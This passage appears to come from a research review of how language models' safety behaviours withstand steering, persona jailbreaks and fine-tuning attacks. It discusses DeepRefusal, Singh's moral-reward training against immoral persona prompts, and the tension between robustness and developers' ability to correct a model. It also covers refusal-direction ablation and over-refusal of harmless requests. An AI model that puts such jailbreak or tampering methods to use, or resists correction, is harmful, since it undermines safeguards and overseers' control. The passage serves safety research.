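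*Fool's Gold* (2026) concludes from work of this kind that a test of durability can mislead unless the tester redesigns the attack for the defended model. It also cites evidence that further fine-tuning can defeat defences against tampering while preserving a model's abilities. Xie and colleagues explicitly exclude such attacks from their study. Their results support the conclusion that training can make refusal much less dependent on one known direction in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, but they do not show that an attacker who can retrain the model would fail.

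### Moral rewards under pressure

DeepRefusal trains one behaviour to withstand one kind of attack. Singh (2026), in *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, took a broader approach by training Gemma 2 27B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B to reason morally, then testing whether their choices held up when a prompt gave them an immoral persona.

The models played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate. One version of the training rewarded moral actions in the game, and another used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to score the model's moral reasoning. In the main experiment, a quarter of the training games included a prompt meant to talk the model out of acting morally.

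Singh then gave Gemma 2 27B 205 short scenarios unrelated to the game, such as whether to sell medicine to a poor family at a loss. Each offered four actions, rated from 0 to 1 for harm, deception, manipulation, selfishness and unfairness. The average is the model's score, and lower is better. Singh tested each model alone and with five persona prompts, including an expert who dismisses morality, a false system update and Lord Varys, the spymaster from *Game of Thrones*. The last column gives accuracy on 200 questions from ETHICS, a test of moral judgement, without a persona prompt:

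| Training | Score without a persona | Average rise with a persona | Moral judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.060 | +0.175 | 78.0% |
| Random reward, with persona prompts | 0.062 | +0.168 | 78.1% |
| Reward for moral actions | 0.041 | +0.045 | 67.2% |
| Reward for moral reasoning | 0.045 | +0.030 | 67.9% |

Training with a moral reward made Gemma's choices far more stable. Training with random rewards and the same exposure to persona prompts made almost no difference, so exposure alone was not enough. In a smaller test, a version that had never seen the prompts in training also resisted most of them, so exposure was not necessary either.

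It is less certain that moral content caused the improvement. Gemma already cooperated in over 95% of rounds, so it received the reward for moral actions in only 10 of 3,040 cases, yet that reward produced most of the benefit. Singh acknowledges that some other property of a rare reward might be responsible. The reasoning reward was not compared with a judge that rewards well-structured reasoning with no moral content. Moral judgement also fell by about 10 points, which would not be expected if the model had simply become more moral.

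The prompt to play the fictional character Lord Varys still affected the trained model most. The model scored 0.167 under this prompt, compared with 0.280 for the untrained model and about 0.05 for the trained model under each of the other four prompts. An unnamed fictional character had little effect on the trained model, which scored 0.048, possibly because named characters give a model a more detailed personality to imitate. Training did not reduce the effect of Varys in the smaller Gemma, and the results for Llama were too noisy to show whether it did there.

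### One direction that does most of the work

Singh next asked whether steering could reproduce the benefit without any training. The steering vector was the average difference, at one middle layer, between the activations of the model trained on moral reasoning and those of the original model on the same persona prompts. Adding it to the original model reduced the average rise in the score from 0.173 to 0.054, compared with 0.030 for the trained model:

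(0.173 − 0.054) / (0.173 − 0.030) ≈ 83%

Singh reports fiction as the exception, with only 29% recovered. But that 29% is the fall in the original model's score, not the share of training's benefit that steering reproduced. The scores under each prompt allow a like-for-like comparison:

| Persona prompt | Original | Steered | Trained | Share of training's improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatist | 0.250 | 0.122 | 0.051 | 64% |
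| Expert authority | 0.234 | 0.097 | about 0.05 | about 75% |
| Lord Varys | 0.280 | 0.198 | 0.167 | 73% |
| False system update | 0.257 | 0.072 | 0.054 | 91% |
| "Immoral is ethical" argument | 0.154 | 0.076 | 0.052 | 76% |

By this measure, steering reproduced the effect of training about as well on fiction prompts as on the others. Fiction stands out because training itself left much of the problem there unsolved.

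The same vector had no useful effect at the other layers Singh tried, so the result is not a general effect of adding any vector at any layer. But Singh computed the vector from the same scenarios and persona prompts used in the test and chose the strength after seeing the results. The benefit might be smaller on new scenarios.

One direction could reproduce most of the gain because the training was shallow. Beckmann and Butlin point out that LoRA, the lightweight form of fine-tuning that Singh used, can learn to add a constant vector to the residual stream. If it did that here, training would be equivalent to steering, and anyone with access to the activations could subtract the vector.

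Alternatively, the training may have changed the model in many ways whose combined effect on these choices is easy to summarise. Three findings favour this explanation. Moral rewards changed Gemma's activations across the network much more than random rewards did. When Singh switched off individual attention heads in the trained model while it played Varys, 25 of the 160 tested seemed to support moral choices and 38 seemed to work against them. Some of these effects may be noise, because there were only 30 scenarios. Steering lowered accuracy on the moral judgement test by only 3.5 points, about a third as much as training did, so training must have done something that the vector does not capture.

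One would also expect a simple description if the original model could already make good choices. Without a persona prompt, it scored nearly as well as the trained model. Training only had to keep it using the ethical knowledge it already had, and a small shift might be enough for that.

Neither finding shows how fragile the result is. Adding the direction to the original model produces most of the behaviour, but this does not show that the trained model needs the direction. Singh does not report the reverse test, which would remove the direction from the trained model. That test could go either way, because ablating a single direction often ends refusal but barely changed Gemma-3-27B's choices between tasks. If removing the direction made the moral choices collapse, the training would be shallow in the sense that matters for safety, however widely it had changed the activations.

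### The cost of a model that cannot be moved

Developers can also use steering to correct a model, for example to reduce flattery or to stop it refusing harmless requests. Activation capping is also a form of steering. A model that cancelled every disturbance to its activations would resist these corrections as well as attacks.

DeepRefusal training makes some models refuse far more harmless requests. Slightly weakening the refusal direction may no longer fix this, because the training has taught the models to refuse without that direction. Developers would then have to retrain them.

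DeepRefusal trains a model to keep refusing when something suppresses refusal, but not to resist steering towards refusal or honesty. Protecting a few behaviours against removal leaves much more room to correct the model than training it to resist steering in general.

There is little evidence so far that models have a general resistance to steering. McKenzie and colleagues saw Llama-3.3-70B recover from vectors added at a single layer, but did not test edits to several layers at once, such as capping. The models that Rivera and Africa trained to detect steering did not resist it. In the test with factual questions, the researchers made new vectors for each trained model, so the failure cannot be due to vectors that suited only the original model.

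Keeping a model easy to correct by steering also has a drawback, because a correction that looks safe on ordinary requests can weaken the model against an attacker. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) reports that steering methods which improved models' usefulness generally preserved refusal of plainly harmful requests but left the models more vulnerable to jailbreaks. Robustness to jailbreaks fell by 35–55% in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and the methods that improved usefulness most tended to reduce robustness most.

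How much the conflict matters depends on who can access the model's activations. If a company keeps its model's weights private, outsiders cannot steer it directly, so the company has less reason to give up steering as a means of correction. With an open-weight model, anyone can steer the activations, so robustness is more valuable. The developer also gives up less by making the model robust, because it cannot use steering to correct copies that other people run.

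Developers can still retrain the model in both cases, and so can attackers if the weights are public. The fine-tuning attacks that *Fool's Gold* describes are a problem for a defence against misuse, but they also suggest that anyone who can change a hardened model's weights can still correct it. A defence that also blocked retraining would be much riskier, because a mistake in the trained character would then be as hard to remove as the safeguards.
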